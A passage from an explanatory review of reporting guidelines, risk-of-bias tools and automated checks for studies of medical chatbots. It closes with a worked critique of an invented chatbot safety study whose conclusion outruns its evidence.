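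Few such data exist. Six of the eight cancer chatbot studies date from 2025, and only one cited TRIPOD-LLM or any other guideline for language models. As of early December 2026, no audit of studies published after CHART appears to have tested whether CHART improved them. Gringras and Salahshoor's audit runs to April 2026 but did not examine this question.

*Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* and *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* both include a completed CHART checklist. Authors who volunteer a checklist are probably more careful than average, so comparing their papers with others would exaggerate CHART's effect. A fairer test would compare journals that start to require CHART with similar journals that don't, before and after the change.

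Older guidelines give some reason for optimism, since journals that endorsed CONSORT published more complete reports. Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, used a language model to check 21,041 trial reports. The average share of CONSORT items reported rose from 27% in 1966–1990 to 57% in 2010–2024. CONSORT can't explain the whole rise, because it dates from 1996 and medical publishing changed in many other ways over those decades. Across the full period, only 16% of reports described how the researchers concealed the allocation, even though poor reporting of this was one of the original reasons for having a checklist.

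A guideline can also exist for years without much effect. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* found that studies of conventional models for predicting the course of COVID-19 reported an average of 38% of the items in TRIPOD, which was already several years old when the pandemic began. Studies of machine learning models reported 28% of the items in TRIPOD+AI, though many were probably written before it came out. For CHART to do better, journals will probably have to check the form instead of just asking for it.

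### Tools for judging the design

A complete report may still describe a bad study. In 2025 the CHART Collaborative wrote that no quality appraisal tool existed for chatbot studies. In *Critical Appraisal Tools for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Studies*, Cabello, Ruiz Garcia and colleagues (2025) searched the literature up to April 2024 and found 46 tools for clinical studies of AI. Of these, 26 were reporting guidelines and only two were risk-of-bias tools.

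A risk-of-bias tool divides a study into domains, such as how researchers chose the participants. Reviewers answer a few signalling questions about each domain and then rate its risk of bias as low, high or unclear. They usually choose "unclear" if the report lacks the necessary information, so these tools work best on well-reported studies.

QUADAS-2 is the standard tool for assessing diagnostic accuracy studies. Its four domains are patient selection, the index test, the reference standard, and flow and timing. The last covers whether patients dropped out of the analysis or received different reference tests. PROBAST is for prediction models, and its domains are participants, predictors, outcomes and statistical analysis. Its 2025 update, PROBAST+AI, covers machine learning and has separate parts for developing a model and for evaluating one.

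Reviewers have adapted both tools to language models. Unger and colleagues used a modified QUADAS-2 for the nephrology studies. In *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models*, Shan, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the original PROBAST to 30 studies but dropped signalling questions they considered irrelevant to generative AI. They rated 20 of the 30 at high risk of bias, mainly because those studies used cases with known diagnoses. Fourteen studies also had small test sets.

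PROBAST makes some sense for these studies, because a diagnosis is a kind of prediction. But 11 of the 30 took at least some of their cases from published case reports, which might have been in the models' training data, and the original PROBAST has no question about that. PROBAST fits a study of health advice even less well, because it expects a set of predictors and a probability, and such a study might have a patient's question about ibuprofen and three paragraphs of advice.

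A tool for studies like the MediChat evaluation appeared in April 2026. Ye, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool*, present AQAT:RoB, for studies in which people judge a language model's answers to free-text questions. It has five domains:

- *Questions*: whether they reflect the intended use, how the researchers selected them, and whether the researchers altered them
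- *Reference answers*: where they came from, and how the researchers chose among several good ones
- *Model answers*: how many the researchers generated for each question, and which ones they graded
- *Evaluators*: whether they had the right expertise, and whether they knew which answers came from a model
- *Outcomes*: whether the measures fit the aim, and whether the researchers chose them in advance

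Ye and colleagues seem to overstate their case when they argue that older tools don't cover the choice of questions at all. A reviewer can largely assess that choice with the first domain of QUADAS-2 by treating the questions as patients. The advantage of AQAT:RoB is that reviewers don't have to adapt the domain themselves, so they won't adapt it in different ways.

The early evidence on the tool is encouraging but thin. Four doctors tried it on 16 studies, with two assessing each study. They agreed on 86.1% of ratings (kappa 0.70). Agreement was best on how researchers selected the questions (kappa 0.86) and worst on model answers (kappa 0.30), the domain in which a rater would mark a team down for reporting only the best of several runs. Two of the four doctors had helped develop the tool, and most of the experts involved were from Alberta.

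AQAT:RoB assumes human graders, so a reviewer has to judge a model grader some other way. None of its domains covers agreement between graders or the width of the confidence interval. Risk-of-bias tools often leave out precision because a small study can be unbiased, but the reviewer still has to consider precision before accepting a safety claim.

### Checking reports automatically

Journals receive too many manuscripts for editors to check every checklist item by hand, and a language model can read a paper in seconds. In *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston (2026) gave three models the same prompt and 20 published trials. The models scored each trial on 37 CONSORT items, with one point for a fully reported item and half a point for a partly reported one.

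| Model | Mean compliance | Trials scoring at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 80.8% | 5 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.4% | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.7% | 0 of 20 |

The gap between the highest and lowest mean scores equals almost ten of the 37 items. The models' ratings of individual items also differed, with weighted kappas between 0.31 and 0.49. If a journal rejected papers below a fixed score, whether a paper was rejected could depend on which model the journal used.

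The experiment can't show which model was right, because no person scored the trials. Each model also scored each trial only once, so some of the disagreement on individual items may come from sampling variability, though the consistent difference in strictness is harder to explain that way.

Part of the trouble was that Tsybulnik and colleagues gave no points for items that didn't apply. CONSORT has items on changes to the methods, changes to the outcomes, interim analyses and why a trial stopped, and many trials have nothing to report for some of these. If none of the four applied, a flawless report could score at most 33 out of 37, or 89%, just below the 90% threshold. The models disagreed most on the item about why the trial ended or stopped, and agreed almost completely on whether authors had described the background and aims.

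Srinivasan and colleagues had run into the same problem. Their model often treated an event that hadn't happened as one the authors had failed to report, so the researchers removed the same four items from their analysis. Their results were otherwise better. They gave the model the whole article with one checklist item at a time, and asked for its reasoning, a decision and its confidence.

GPT-4o-mini made the right decision 81% of the time on 50 trials that people had already labelled. When it credited an item, it was right 97% of the time, but it found only 77% of the items that authors had reported. Srinivasan and colleagues then kept only its high-confidence decisions, which were 92% accurate on the labelled trials. Four reviewers checked its work on 70 articles from the larger set and judged 81% of its assessments correct, 10% partly correct and 8% wrong.

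That accuracy is good enough to study trends across thousands of papers, as long as the model makes similar errors in each period, but not to decide whether to accept or reject a single manuscript. It would be better for the model to quote the passage that satisfies each item, or mark the item as missing or not applicable, and for an editor to check the result. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but a journal would still need to test its chosen model against human reviewers. Neither experiment covered CHART. Finding a passage about the graders is also much easier than judging whether they were suitable.

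### A complete report with an unsupported conclusion

Suppose a journal receives this invented summary of the MediChat study:

> We assessed the health advice that MediChat, a generative AI chatbot, gives to adults who take long-term medicines. MediChat uses MediChat 3, a closed-source base model. ExampleCorp last updated both on 14 August 2026 and describes the model's development in its model report. We used the free website in Leeds, UK, on 9 and 10 November 2026, with web search turned off and a new chat for each question. One pharmacist wrote 50 questions from a prescribing guide and revised the wording over three rounds until MediChat's answers were clear. No patients took part. We chose 50 questions because similar studies used 40 to 60. The same pharmacist graded the answers, knowing that MediChat had written them, and accepted those that agreed with the guide. We calculated percentages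 and did not assess reproducibility. MediChat gave acceptable answers to 35 questions (70%). Of the other 15 answers, nine left out a warning, four were out of date and two were vague. We looked for harmful, biased or misleading answers and found none. MediChat is safe for patients.

The full manuscript has a suitable title, a structured abstract, a review of earlier research, a stated aim, and a discussion of limitations and implications. It includes statements on funding, conflicts of interest, ethics and permission to use the guide. The supplements contain every prompt and answer, the grades and a protocol dated 20 November. The researchers have therefore satisfied every applicable CHART item, but they haven't shown that MediChat is safe.

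| What the researchers reported | CHART item | Problem | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search was off | 4a | Patients use the default setting, with search on | Run the questions again with the default settings |
| A pharmacist wrote the questions | 5ai, 5aii | Patients may forget to mention a medicine | Draw questions at random from real messages |
| Three rounds of rewording | 5a | The researchers fitted the prompts to the test questions | Freeze the prompt style and test it on new questions |
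| One grader, who knew the source | 7bi, 7biii | The score depends on one person's judgement | Have two other people grade independently, and publish their agreement |
| 50 questions, as in similar studies | 8 | The number has no connection with the risk | Add: "We could not rule out harmful answers to 5% of such questions" |
| No test of reproducibility | 9a | A good answer may be followed by a dangerous one | Run the riskiest questions 30 times each |
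| 70%, with no interval | 10a | The score looks more exact than it is | Add: "95% confidence interval 56% to 81%" |
| No harmful answers | 10c | The researchers never defined harm | Define it, and grade all 50 answers again |
| A protocol dated 20 November | 12d | The researchers wrote it after collecting the answers | Add: "We wrote the protocol after seeing the answers" |

The most serious fault is in the results on harm. The researchers found nine answers that left out a warning and four that were out of date, yet they called none of them harmful or misleading. If one of the nine failed to tell a woman on warfarin that ibuprofen could make her bleed, most doctors would call that answer harmful or misleading.

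Because the researchers published every answer, as CHART requires, outsiders can check the grading. Suppose two independent pharmacists write down which omissions could injure someone, then grade the answers again and find three harmful ones. The rate of harmful answers would be 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 16%.

Other faults can be fixed only with new data, such as the repeated runs of the riskiest questions. Disclosing that the protocol was late would warn readers, but the grading criteria would remain just as open to hindsight.

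On AQAT:RoB, the study would probably get a low-risk rating for its reference answers, which came from a recognised guide, and for its model answers, because the pharmacist graded the only answer to each question. It would get a high-risk rating for its questions, evaluators and outcomes. Ye and colleagues leave the overall rating to the user but expect that one high-risk domain will usually make the whole study high risk.

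Even if the researchers fixed every fault in the table, the word "safe" would still be unsupported. Nobody in the study read MediChat's advice and acted on it, and Bean and colleagues' trial showed how much can go wrong at that stage. To support the claim, the researchers would need to say what rate of harm they consider acceptable and then compare people who use MediChat with people who use their normal sources.

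Until then, they should change the conclusion. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots* offers a good model. Its researchers put 61 questions about bacterial vaginosis to five chatbots over five days and found unsafe or potentially misleading content from every one. They state that their results do not establish repeatable performance, user comprehension or real-world safety. The MediChat researchers could write something similar with the data they already have:

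> On 9 and 10 November 2026, we asked the free version of MediChat 3 50 questions with web search off. One pharmacist judged 35 of the answers acceptable (70%, 95% confidence interval 56% to 81%). Nine answers left out a warning. We had adjusted the wording of the questions to suit MediChat, and we asked each one once. We did not study patients. Our results do not show that MediChat is safe for patients to use.
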